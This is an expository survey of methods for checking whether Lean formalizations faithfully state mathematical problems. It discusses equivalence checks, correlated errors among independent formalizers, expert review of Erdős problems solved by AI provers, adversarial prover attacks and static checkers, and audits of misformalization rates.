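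Yu and colleagues propose a standard stricter than logical equivalence. Two statements with hypotheses count as equivalent only if a single matching of their variables makes both their hypotheses and their conclusions equivalent. This prevents unrelated theorems from counting as equivalent just because both are true. It also appears to treat the two correct versions of Goldbach's conjecture above as different, because the first has hypotheses about an even number n and the second about its half, k. That seems too strict for validating an open problem, where the substitution n = 2k is harmless.

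### Agreement as a test of machine-written statements

Much of the research on automated comparison uses ProofNetVerif, a collection of 3,752 pairs of reference statements and candidate translations. Humans labelled each candidate as faithful or unfaithful, but other researchers have disputed some of these labels. Li and colleagues changed 102 of the 471 positive labels in the test portion they used. Yu and colleagues, applying their own criterion to a larger portion, disagreed with 340 of 1,127.

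The error rates below therefore depend on who labelled the pairs. The last column includes inconclusive results.

| Measure | Study and data | Wrong matches accepted | True matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)*, miniF2F | 0 of 83 | 108 of 122 |
| Definitional equality | Same | 0 of 83 | 78 of 122 |
| BEq | Same | 1 of 83 | 65 of 122 |
| BEq+ | Li and colleagues, ProofNetVerif | 10 of 934 | 141 of 369 |
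| SemantEq-Eval, limited to four kinds of step | Same | 0 of 934 | 127 of 369 |
| BEq+ | Yu and colleagues, ProofNetVerif | 2 of 2,236 | 39% of 787 |
| BEq+ with a language model as prover | Same | 16 of 2,236 | 31% of 787 |
| ACE | Same | 0.1–0.2% of 2,236 | 41–44% of 787 |

On these data, a positive result is usually right, but all the measures miss many true matches. Li and colleagues' relabelling makes their own search look somewhat better than it is, because they reviewed 88 of the 102 changed pairs after their tools had failed to certify them. With the original labels, the search missed 229 of 471 pairs.

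Giving BEq+ a stronger prover increased both correct and incorrect acceptances. Yu and colleagues assembled 50 pairs of unrelated true statements, and BEq+ accepted 94–96% of them as equivalent, depending on the prover, while ACE accepted none. Such false matches should be rarer for an open problem, since a prover can't simply prove both statements, but these studies used exercises with known solutions and did not measure that.

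All the measures in the table also need a trusted reference. *ReForm* (2025) found errors of meaning in 16.4% of miniF2F's human-written statements and 38.5% of ProofNet's. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a candidate will pass if it contains the same mistake as the reference.

Agreement is less common in research mathematics. In *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization*, Khaitan, Ortega and Fowl (2026) had a model write statements inside existing Lean projects. Of the model's statements, 30% agreed with the project's own version. Training on 4,076 examples of how Lean formalizations depart from their sources raised this to 39%.

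An open problem usually has no trusted formalization to check against, so people can only compare candidate formalizations with one another. *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024) has a model translate the same text several times, groups the equivalent results and scores each one by the size of its group. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) used security requirements for cloud services to test the rule of choosing the largest group. In 5 of the 20 cases that experts judged, the chosen formula did not guarantee what was required. A model that misreads a sentence once is likely to misread it again, so the largest group can consist of translations with the same error.

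Acar and Goldweber instead arrange the candidates by logical strength and ask a language model only about the difference between neighbours. This method led to no unsafe choices in the same 20 cases, but to at least three on a further 152 statements. It would also suit mathematics. The Goldbach version with `1 ≤ k` implies the one with `2 ≤ k` and adds only the claim that 2 is a sum of two primes, which a reader can judge without rereading either statement.

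### When formalizers share an error

The estimate that two formalizers would both be wrong 2% of the time assumed that their errors were independent. But formalizers usually read the same source, build on the same library and may use the same AI model. If one writes `2 ≤ n` for Goldbach's conjecture and the other `1 ≤ k`, both wrongly include the number 2, and the equivalence proof still succeeds. Both could plausibly make this mistake because Goldbach counted 1 as a prime, so 2 = 1 + 1 was a valid case for him.

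Comparing two formalizations also misses a faulty definition in a library they share. The proof that the two Goldbach versions are equivalent uses no fact about primes, so it would still work if `Nat.Prime` meant "is a perfect square".

*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a failure of this kind in software for a satellite catalogue. Two supposedly separate checks imported the same table of status codes, so they could never disagree about a code. No one noticed the errors until someone went back to the catalogue's own documentation.

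People also make the same errors when they share no code. *MechGeo* (2026) asked three experts to judge 200 machine-written geometry statements in Lean, and a majority accepted 157. A search for counterexamples then refuted 22 of those, mostly because of degenerate figures or point orders that the experts had overlooked.

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when they hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the output. This approach assumed that separately written programs fail independently, which Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. 27 students at two universities wrote programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told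 not to discuss it with each other.

Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, sometimes eight at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level. Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it.

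Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and got a similar result. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems, each writing in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle containing three points, they computed the circle through all three, which is too large if the triangle is obtuse.

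Knight and Leveson gave boundary conditions as an example of what people get wrong even when they work independently. Formal statements often go wrong at boundaries too, such as n = 0 or a degenerate triangle, so comparing independent formalizations may be least reliable at catching these common errors.

### Making the versions more independent

Supporters of comparison can reply that partly independent versions still help. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. Formalizers can also investigate disagreements instead of voting. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a circuit-design tool with two separate implementations, argues in discussing Knight and Leveson's result that if any disagreement stops the work until someone explains it, only errors common to both versions get through. An equivalence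 proof is a demanding comparison of this kind because it covers every case, not just a million random ones.

The remaining risk depends on how different the versions are. Writing them in different languages may not help much. Ron and colleagues found 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. Switching proof assistants has a similar limitation. Isabelle, for instance, shares Lean's conventions about zero, so a formalizer who forgets them can make the same mistake in both systems. A Lean proof also can't refer to an Isabelle statement, so someone must first translate one version into the other's language, which may introduce new errors.

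Using another proof assistant brings in a different library with separately written definitions. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026), a study of Gödel's ontological argument, checks its theorems in both Isabelle and Lean. This protects against faults in either system, but the same author worked on both formalizations with help from the same AI assistant, so a misreading of the argument could easily appear in both.

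A second formalization by a different person working from a different text is probably a better safeguard. Second versions already exist for famous problems. Schlesinger's *Open Conjecture Formalizations* contains separate Lean statements of a dozen conjectures, including Goldbach's, Legendre's and Hadamard's. Comparing versions can expose one formalizer's mistakes, but not a fault in a Mathlib definition that all the versions use.

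Formalizers who work from different texts can catch errors introduced when one paper restates another. For example, Erdős and Hajnal posed a question about graphs in 1968, and a 1969 paper restated it in a way that accidentally made it trivial. If one person had formalized the 1968 version and another the 1969 version, deriving the first statement from the second would have required solving the original problem, and their failure to do so would have sent them back to the sources. When a problem has only one written source, any ambiguity in the text affects both formalizers.

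## The case for expert reading, and problems whose source is unclear

Two people who formalize an ambiguous text can misread it in the same way, and a proof that their versions are equivalent will not reveal the mistake. Some mathematicians therefore hold that only a person who knows the problem can say what its author meant. In their view, solved cases, counterexamples and second formalizations help clarify what the Lean statement means, but that person still has to decide whether it is the right question. Even choosing the tests takes knowledge of the problem, because a tester has to know which published results concern the intended statement rather than an easier one.

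### Correct answers to the wrong questions

In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose, not in Lean. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that its built-in checker passed 212 answers, and that human mathematicians could definitively grade 200 of them. The mathematicians judged 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had intended.

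The other 50 were valid answers to a different reading of the problem, often a trivial one. This usually happened because nobody had given Aletheia the website's definitions, and terms such as "convolution" and "complete" have more than one accepted meaning. In other cases the website or Erdős's paper contained a mistake. A formalizer who knows Lean but not the field could make the same wrong choices, and Lean would accept the resulting statements.

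Misreadings that make a problem easier are more likely to lead to a solution, so they are overrepresented among the 63. Aletheia also chose its own reading each time, whereas a Lean statement fixes one in advance. For both reasons, these figures don't mean that four in five formal statements are wrong. But automated provers are also more likely to solve statements that an error has made easier, so a newly solved statement deserves more suspicion than a typical one.

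Feng and colleagues considered using Lean to check answers and saw two limitations. Little of the research literature exists in Lean, so a prover has few theorems to work with. Many problems on the website are also flawed if taken literally, so an expert must still judge whether a verified proof addresses the intended meaning. The team spent more effort on that judgment, and on searching the literature for earlier solutions, than on any other step. During this last stage, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five, although nobody had found a mathematical error in the four that dropped out.

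### Erdős Problem 75

The appendix to the Aletheia study describes a misstatement that would have been hard to notice without specialists. The chromatic number of a graph is the fewest colours needed to colour its vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them. Problem 75 asks for a graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity. The graph must also satisfy a second condition. For every ε > 0 and all large enough n, any n of its vertices must include an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) vertices.

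Aletheia derived a positive answer from a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. Another Google model answered a stronger question, in which the independent set must contain a fixed fraction of the n vertices. Outside experts then pointed out that the graph itself was supposed to have only ℵ₁ vertices. The website had copied the problem accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left out that condition. Erdős had stated the problem correctly in a 1982 paper with Hajnal and Szemerédi, and he did so again in another 1995 paper.

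The second model's graph shows how much the condition matters. Its vertices are the pairs (x, y) with x < y from a very large ordered set D, and an edge joins (x, y) to (y, z). To find a large independent set among any n vertices, we can put each element of D at random into one of two halves and keep the pairs whose first element is in the first half and whose second element is in the second. No edge joins two of these pairs, because their shared element would have to be in both halves. Each pair is kept with probability 1/4, so some choice of halves keeps at least n/4 of the n pairs.

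The proof that the chromatic number is ℵ₁ assumes the continuum hypothesis, that there are exactly ℵ₁ infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. It also needs D to have more than ℵ₁ elements, which gives the graph too many vertices for the intended problem.

We also can't discard the extra vertices. Any ℵ₁ vertices involve at most ℵ₁ elements of D, so we can give each element its own sequence of 0s and 1s. We then colour the pair (x, y) by the first place where the sequences of x and y differ, together with the digit of x at that place. If (x, y) and (y, z) had the same colour, x and y would have the same digit at a place where they differ, which is impossible. This colouring uses only countably many colours, so the smaller graph no longer has chromatic number ℵ₁.

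A suspiciously easy proof is a common sign of a misformalization, but looking for one would not have helped here because the altered problem was not trivial. The specialists recognized the mistake because they knew what the question was supposed to be.

### How Bloom chose statements for FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark in which AI systems try to prove or disprove open conjectures in Lean, depends heavily on one expert's judgment. Bloom selected 65 of the 652 problems still open on the website, and these appear in the benchmark as 68 conjectures.

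*Formal Conjectures* already had Lean statements for 48 of these problems, and the benchmark took 50 conjectures from it. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that when the repository had a default statement as well as variants or separate parts, Bloom chose the one that best represented the problem. Some problems, such as 138, 208 and 812, were not well posed and contained several possible questions. For these, Bloom chose the question that seemed to capture the spirit of the problem, which was usually but not always the hardest. The answer to the Hadwiger–Nelson problem is a number, which doesn't fit a prove-or-disprove format, so the benchmark has three conjectures for it, one each for the answers 5, 6 and 7.

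The other 17 problems had no Lean statement. An AI pipeline wrote 18 conjectures for them, and Bloom checked whether each one represented the original problem.

Testing could not have settled these choices. If a problem contains three questions, a formalizer can state all three correctly in Lean, and each statement will pass its own tests. Choosing the one that matters takes someone who knows why people care about the problem.

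Bloom's expertise is in the problems, but the review also required reading Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the 18 new statements as fairly simple and reports that they had passed an initial review. It also warns that errors may remain because the team are not Lean experts, and says they were looking for more reviewers.

### The two versions of Erdős Problem 124

Problem 124 became well known in November 2025, when Boris Alexeev used the automated prover Aristotle to solve the version on the website. Let d₁, …, dᵣ be whole numbers, all at least 3, such that the fractions 1/(dᵢ − 1) add up to at least 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is the sum of r numbers, where the digits of the i-th number in base dᵢ are all 0 or 1.

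Erdős posed this version in two problem collections in 1997. Burr, Erdős and colleagues had studied a harder version in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (1996). Their conjecture allows only the powers from dᵏ upward, for any chosen k ≥ 1, and requires that the bases have no common factor. The easier 1997 version has k = 0, so it allows d⁰ = 1 for every base.

Allowing 1 makes a short proof possible. List all the powers of all the bases in increasing order, including one copy of 1 for each base, and add them to a collection one at a time. Suppose that the powers collected so far have total S and that their sums cover every integer from 0 to S. If the next power M is at most S + 1, including it extends the range to S + M. So it is enough to show that M never exceeds S + 1. For each base d, let dᵐ be the smallest power not yet collected. The collected powers of d add up to

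(dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (M − 1)/(d − 1),

because dᵐ is at least M. Adding this up over all the bases gives S ≥ M − 1, since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. Every positive integer is therefore a sum of the required kind.

If k = 1, each base contributes 1 less to the total, so we know only that S ≥ M − 1 − r, and the argument fails. The condition on common factors also becomes necessary. For example, the bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 satisfy the condition on fractions, since theirs add up to about 1.05. Their sums cover every positive integer if 1 is allowed, but are all multiples of 3 if it is not.

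In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users whether Aristotle's result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems first had to confirm the statement. He suspected an issue with the Lean version. The Lean version did have an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof never used it, so the proof fully settled the 1997 version.

About two and a half hours after Buzzard's message, Bloom explained that there were two versions of the problem. Aristotle had solved the easier one, and its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind in 1997 and written it down wrongly. But the 1996 paper did not mention the easy solution, which Bloom took as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. An expert could therefore tell which version had been solved, but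 could not be certain which one Erdős had meant in 1997.

As of May 2026, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* states the two versions as separate theorems. It credits the solution of the easier one to Alexeev and Aristotle and lists the other only as a conjecture from the 1996 paper.

### Would a solved case have exposed the difference?

Burr and colleagues also proved a partial result for the bases 3, 4 and 7, which just meet the condition on fractions, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. This result might have revealed the difference between the two versions, depending on how the tester worded it.

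Google DeepMind's page describes the case as writing every large integer as a + b + c, where a, b and c have only the digits 0 and 1 in bases 3, 4 and 7 respectively. This wording allows a units digit of 1, so the result follows from the easier version by substituting these three bases, and the tester would not notice a problem.

If the tester instead words the case like the 1996 conjecture, with only the powers from dᵏ upward for some k ≥ 1, substitution no longer works. The easier version gives sums that may include up to three 1s, and there is no obvious way to remove them. For example, 6 = 4 + 1 + 1, but 6 is not a sum of distinct numbers from 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. One small exception does not matter to a claim about large integers, but a tester who tried to derive the general case would hit the same difficulty and see that the two versions differ.

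So the check exposes the difference only if the tester takes the restriction on powers from the 1996 paper. A tester who works from a paraphrase that omits the restriction will miss the error. Proving the website's version for 3, 4 and 7 would not reveal it either, because that version is true for all bases.

### When the source leaves something out

Erdős Problem 728 asks when a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!. The text asked, for given positive numbers ε and C, whether there are a, b and n with a and b both greater than εn and

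a + b > n + C log n.

If ε is less than 1, we can take a = b = n for a large n. Both products are then n! · n!, and a + b − n = n, which is more than C log n. For larger ε, we can take n = 1, a = m and b = m + 1 with m greater than ε. The quotient (2m)!/(m! · (m + 1)!) is a Catalan number, so it is a whole number. C has no effect because log 1 = 0.

Firsching and colleagues explain that the text had omitted the conditions that ε should be small and that a + b should also be less than n + C′ log n, where C′ is any number greater than C. The upper bound removes the trivial solution. If a = n, then b must be less than C′ log n, which is incompatible with b > εn for large n.

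The corrected Lean statement still has trivial solutions for some values. For example, with ε = 0.01, C = 1 and C′ = 2, a = n = 10 and b = 3 satisfy every condition. But the statement requires a solution for every C and C′, and trivial solutions like this one fail when C and C′ are very close together, so the statement as a whole is not trivial. A reader who tried only a few convenient values could easily conclude that it was.

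The corrected problem had a solution by January 2026. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, a write-up of the Lean proof, Sothanaphan (2026) credits Kevin Barreto with producing the original proofs and Alexeev with using Aristotle to simplify them. Terence Tao observed that the method also allows a + b − n to be as large as exp(c√(log n)) for some small constant c, which is far larger than a constant multiple of log n.

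The main evidence that Erdős intended an upper bound is that the question is trivial without one. This is weaker than the evidence for Problem 75, where other papers contain the missing condition. People sometimes pose easy questions without noticing, and Erdős may have done so with Problem 124.

Erdős Problem 978 concerns the values of an irreducible polynomial f of degree k that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. Attempts to formalize it also exposed missing hypotheses. In addition to k > 3, the revised question requires that k is not a power of two and that, for each prime p, some value f(n) is not divisible by p^(k−2).

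The first two conditions are not enough by themselves. Consider

f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8.

This polynomial has degree 5 and is irreducible, because modulo 5 it becomes n⁵ − n + 3, which does not factor. A product of five consecutive integers is a multiple of 120, so every value of f is a multiple of 8, which is 2^(5−2). The third condition is needed to exclude f.

The reason for excluding powers of two is less clear. The exclusion would suit a question about the power k − 1, since 2^(k−1) divides k! exactly when k is a power of two. In this question it rules out polynomials such as n⁴ + 2, which satisfies the third condition because its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 3. A specialist who knows the question's origin has to decide whether the exclusion belongs.

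### Problem 918 and the words "at most"

Problem 918 is the Erdős and Hajnal question that included the words "at most" in a 1968 paper but not in a 1969 paper. The 1968 version asks whether there is a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ (the next infinity after ℵ₁) such that every induced subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices has chromatic number at most ℵ₀ (the countable infinity). The 1969 paper and the website refer only to subgraphs, without specifying that they are induced.

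Without "at most", the answer is trivially no. If ordinary subgraphs count, we can take ℵ₁ vertices and delete all the edges between them, which leaves a graph with chromatic number 1 instead of ℵ₀.

If only induced subgraphs count, the argument needs one more step. Any ℵ₁ vertices can be coloured with countably many colours. One colour must appear on ℵ₁ of them, because a countable union of countable sets is countable. Those ℵ₁ vertices induce a subgraph with no edges, so its chromatic number is again 1. Firsching and colleagues report that comments on the website pointed out the trivial solution for ordinary subgraphs, and that the prover AlphaProof found one for induced subgraphs.

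Restoring "at most" corrects the statement, and the word "induced" then no longer matters, because deleting edges cannot increase the number of colours needed. Two formalizers who differed only on that word could prove their corrected statements equivalent. Their statements would also have been equivalent under the 1969 wording, because both would have been false.

### When there is no single intended statement

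For some problems, even the best reader may not find one intended statement. Adamczewski and Bloom describe how part (i) of Erdős Problem 741 depends on the meaning of "density". The density of a set of whole numbers is the limit, as N grows, of the proportion of the numbers up to N that belong to the set. If there is no such limit, the set has no density, but it still has an upper and a lower density, the largest and smallest values that the proportion keeps returning to. For example, the proportion of numbers with an odd number of binary digits (1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31 and so on) fluctuates between about 1/3 and 2/3, so the set of these numbers has lower density 1/3 and upper density 2/3.

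AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's proving system, disproved the version of Problem 741(i) with exact density and proved the version with upper density. The version with lower density is still open. The website now marks the problem as solved, which is a reasonable decision but required human judgment.

A faithfulness check requires an intended statement to compare with. For Problem 741, it can show only that a Lean statement correctly expresses one of the three readings. The sensible course is to state all three and label them clearly. Firsching and colleagues encourage this, and allow several formalizations of one informal claim when the formalizations resolve an ambiguity differently.

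A result about a different statement can settle more than the original question. For Problem 26, AlphaProof Nexus disproved a weaker variant posed by Tenenbaum, which also refutes the original claim. Similarly, an even number greater than 2 that is not a sum of four or fewer primes would refute both Goldbach's conjecture about two primes and the weaker claim about four or fewer. A proof of Tenenbaum's variant, however, would have left Problem 26 open.

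A reader who hears that the prover resolved "a variant of Problem 26" therefore needs to know that the variant is weaker and that the prover disproved it. A short Lean proof that the original claim implies the variant would let the kernel check that the disproof also applies to the original. The original claim would still need a faithful formal statement.

AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine Lean statements from seven Erdős problems. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, these results unambiguously settled only four of the problems (26, 125, 152 and 846). Whether Problem 741 was settled depends on how it is interpreted. The system settled two of the three parts of Problem 12 and only a variant of Problem 138 that Erdős had also posed, so both problems remain open.

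### What expert readers miss

The main objection to relying on experts is that they overlook errors, especially in code. *Formal Conjectures* requires people with both Lean expertise and knowledge of the relevant mathematics to review every contribution. Maintainers of Mathlib and other specialists also audited the initial problems before the repository opened in May 2025. Even so, contributors have since fixed 291 misformalizations, and the later audit of 100 statements found at least 14 unfaithful. Experts can also miss errors in their own field. On one panel, at least two of three experts accepted each of 22 geometry statements that a search for counterexamples then refuted.

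The kinds of errors found also weaken the claim that knowledge of the problem matters most. In 252 of the 291 cases, the source was clear and the formalizer mistranslated it. A Lean expert with the text at hand could have caught most of these without knowing the field. The other 39 came from unstated conventions or mistakes in the source, though this may be an undercount because such errors are the hardest to notice.

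There may also be too much for experts to read. Even at ten minutes per statement, the repository's 7,559 statements would take about 1,260 hours, and the few people who know a particular problem well usually have other work to do. Feng and colleagues used an automated checker to narrow down Aletheia's 700 answers because their experts could not have read them all.

Supporters of expert reading can reply that most statements don't need it until people are about to rely on them, either because the statement is important or because a prover has just resolved it. *Formal Conjectures* already works partly this way, since any proof or disproof of an open statement leads to a manual inspection. For Problem 124, people worked out which version Aristotle had solved within hours of the news.

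Tests can reduce how much code the specialist has to read. A specialist who has never used Lean could miss the difference between the settings `k = 0` and `k = 1` in `sumsOfDistinctPowers`, the Lean definition behind Problem 124. But if the Lean expert took responsibility for a pair of lemmas showing that 1 belongs to the set when `k = 0` but not when `k = 1`, the specialist could decide whether 1 should count.

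Waiting until someone resolves a statement can leave an error undetected, because an error can also make a problem harder. If a formalizer leaves out a hypothesis and the resulting claim is false but hard to refute, provers will fail on it and nothing will prompt anyone to inspect it. In FrontierMath Erdős, 63 of the 68 conjectures remained unresolved after all the attempts that Adamczewski and Bloom reported. Those attempts, including the successful ones, cost more than $220,000 in computing, so for a small set of important problems it makes sense to have experts read the statements first.

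## The case for trying to break the statement, and how many errors remain

Experts can read only a fraction of the formal statements in a large repository, but they can run automated provers on all of them. People who favour this check distrust a statement until provers have failed both to prove it and to refute it. Mathematicians have already worked on most well-known open problems, so a proof that costs a few cents probably relies on a mistake in the Lean statement. Nobody has to collect solved cases or counterexamples first, or guess where the mistake is.

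Such attacks are now cheap enough to be routine. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that Meta built around general-purpose language models. With a cheap model and an estimated limit of $0.30 per problem, it proved 50 of 100 statements chosen at random from those in *Formal Conjectures* that are not open problems. At that limit, one attempt on each of the repository's 1,642 open statements would cost less than $500.

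### How Formal Conjectures attacks its own statements

*Formal Conjectures* mainly uses AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, which can look for a proof of a statement or of its negation. Reviewers run it on new submissions before accepting them, and the maintainers regularly run it and other provers on statements already in the repository. If a prover succeeds on a statement marked as open, a person inspects the result. Either the problem is solved and the maintainers change its label, or the statement is wrong and someone revises it, after which the provers are run on the new version. Firsching and colleagues report that these inspections mainly reveal misformalizations.

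A March 2026 draft of Erdős Problem 7 (pull request 3422) had an immediate proof. The problem concerns covering systems, which are finite lists of residue classes that together contain every integer. For example, the classes 0 mod 2, 0 mod 3, 1 mod 4, 5 mod 6 and 7 mod 12 form a covering system whose moduli are all different. Erdős asked whether the moduli can be all different and all odd.

The draft allowed 1 as a modulus. The class "0 modulo 1" contains every integer, 1 is odd, and a single class has no repeated moduli, so this class alone proves the draft. Finding this proof takes no knowledge of the literature, but a solved case could also have exposed the mistake. Hough and Nielsen proved in 2019 that if the classes cover every integer and their moduli are different and greater than 1, at least one modulus is divisible by 2 or 3. That theorem would be false if stated with the draft's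 definition.

Problem 7 is about whether something exists, so the missing condition made the draft too easy to prove. In a statement about all objects of some kind, a missing condition is more likely to make the statement false, so provers need to attempt refutations as well. Moalla and colleagues' prover found a short disproof of the repository's version of the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture is that any smooth four-dimensional manifold with the same overall shape as the four-dimensional sphere (technically, homotopy equivalent to it) is a smooth copy of that sphere. The Lean version omitted the Hausdorff condition, which requires any two distinct points to have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Geometers usually include this condition in the definition of a manifold. Without it, a line with two origins counts as a one-dimensional manifold, and four-dimensional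 spaces with the same kind of defect refute the Lean version. The repository's correction adds the condition and includes a Lean counterexample to the old version.

Provers can also find errors without being instructed to look for them. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a prover that received a machine-translated competition problem about four primes below 100 and proved its negation. A score that counted only proofs of the original statement would have recorded this as a failure.

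### Checkers for common mistakes

Some programs look only for particular kinds of mistakes and don't attempt a full proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote a set of these static checkers in Lean. The main ones work as follows:

- The counterexample checker substitutes small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, and asks Lean whether the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails.
- The vacuity checker tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses using arithmetic and simplification. It would catch a theorem that assumes both x < 0 and x > 0.
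- The arithmetic checkers look for operations to which Lean assigns a default value. For a division a/b they try to prove that b is not 0, and for a subtraction a − b of natural numbers they try to prove that b is at most a. If they can't, they issue a warning.

The first two checkers produce a proof that something is wrong, but the arithmetic checkers give only warnings, because the condition may hold for a reason they cannot detect.

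A problem in the FormalMath benchmark has contradictory hypotheses. The source gives a sequence a₁, a₂, … such that for every positive n, the terms a_d for all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean version assumes the equation for every natural number n, including 0. In Lean the set of divisors of 0 is empty, so for n = 0 the equation becomes 0 = 1. No sequence satisfies this, so the theorem is vacuously true.

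The number 0 also caused the error in CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite periodic word W in the letters a and b, whose shortest period N is greater than 2ⁿ for some positive integer n. A finite word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in W, and the task is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words. The Lean version expressed "shortest" by assuming that no N′ < N is a period of W. But in Lean, 0 is a period of every word, because shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. Since N is at least 3, the assumption rules out 0 as a period, so it can never hold.

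The correction is to require 0 < N′ < N. The vacuity checker might well have missed this error, because the contradiction appears only after someone substitutes 0 for N′.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran the checkers on 13 released variants of five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Variants | Statements | Findings | Findings with a machine-checked certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
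| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

These totals are not error rates, because many variants contain the same problems and one statement can produce several findings. Half of the certified findings (199, all in ProverBench) are axioms, claims that a file asserts without proof. A prover can cite an axiom to "prove" the same claim, which spoils the benchmark but doesn't show that the claim is unfaithful. The other 199 are better evidence of misformalization. In the full FormalMath set, the checkers certified 141 findings among 5,560 statements, so they proved a defect in at most about 2.5% of them.

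Most of the remaining findings are warnings. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that 42 were correct. In the other 13, the checker had overlooked a condition that made the operation safe.

### What the checkers and the auditors missed

The checkers have no information about the intended problem, and they search only small cases. Another CombiBench problem is to prove that marking the midpoint of every pair among 997 points in the plane gives at least 1,991 marked points. An early Lean version didn't require the 997 points to be different, so 997 copies of one point are a counterexample. A program that tries small integers and short lists will not find it, but a person or a good prover can find it quickly.

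Attempting a proof can also reveal a human auditor's mistake. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a linear algebra exercise as defective because its Lean version omits the hypothesis that the vector space V is finite-dimensional, which they say the theorem needs. Given a linear map T on V, the exercise asks for a subspace U that meets the null space of T only at 0 and has the same image under T as V.

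The theorem also holds in infinite dimensions, so the Lean version is true, though more general than the exercise. With the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms, every subspace of a vector space has a complement. Let U be a complement of the null space of T. Then any v in V is u + k with u in U and T(k) = 0, so T(v) = T(u).

A prover that only looks for proofs provides much less information. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable benchmark statements and tested two provers on the original and corrected versions. For most of the statements, both provers failed on both versions, so the failures did not indicate that the original statements were false.

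### The 291 errors fixed so far

Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 misformalizations, which Firsching and colleagues sort by type:

| Level | Type | Number fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | 48% |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 | 35% |
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | 3% |
| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | 23 | 8% |
| Source | Reporting | 15 | 5% |
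| Source | Mathematical | 1 | 0.3% |

Semantic errors are harder to see than misrepresentation errors, because the Lean text can look right.

The first Lean version of Erdős Problem 274 is an example of a semantic error. The problem is whether a group can be divided into two or more cosets (shifted copies of subgroups) of different sizes, so that each element lies in exactly one. The Lean version used a general notion of partition which, for subgroups, requires only that the parts generate the group, not that they cover it. The remainders on division by 6 meet that definition, because the subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} have different sizes, share only 0 and together generate the group. But neither subgroup contains 1, so they do not cover the group.

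We can't tell from the number 291 how many errors remain. Firsching and colleagues don't say how many of the 291 were found through provers and how many through readers. A statement may also still have other errors after one is fixed. Problem 128, where "subgraph" should have been "induced subgraph", also had a wrong quantifier and a wrong inequality, and contributors needed several more pull requests to repair it.

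### The audit of 100 statements

A random sample gives a better idea of how many errors remain. Firsching and colleagues drew the 100 audited statements uniformly from the repository's statements that were not open problems. The sample contains 50 solved research problems, 34 test statements, 9 API statements and 7 textbook results. After releasing it, they identified the 14 unfaithful statements through later repository fixes, manual checks and checks by language models. The last column of the table gives 95% confidence intervals from an exact binomial calculation.

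| Finding | Number in 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning slightly shifted, at least as hard as intended | 7 | 3–14% |
| Unprovable as written | 4 | 1–10% |
| Weaker than intended | 3 | 1–9% |
| All unfaithful statements | 14 | 8–22% |

The intervals account only for random variation from sampling. Firsching and colleagues call 14% a lower bound because the audit may have missed errors, so the true rate could be above 22%.

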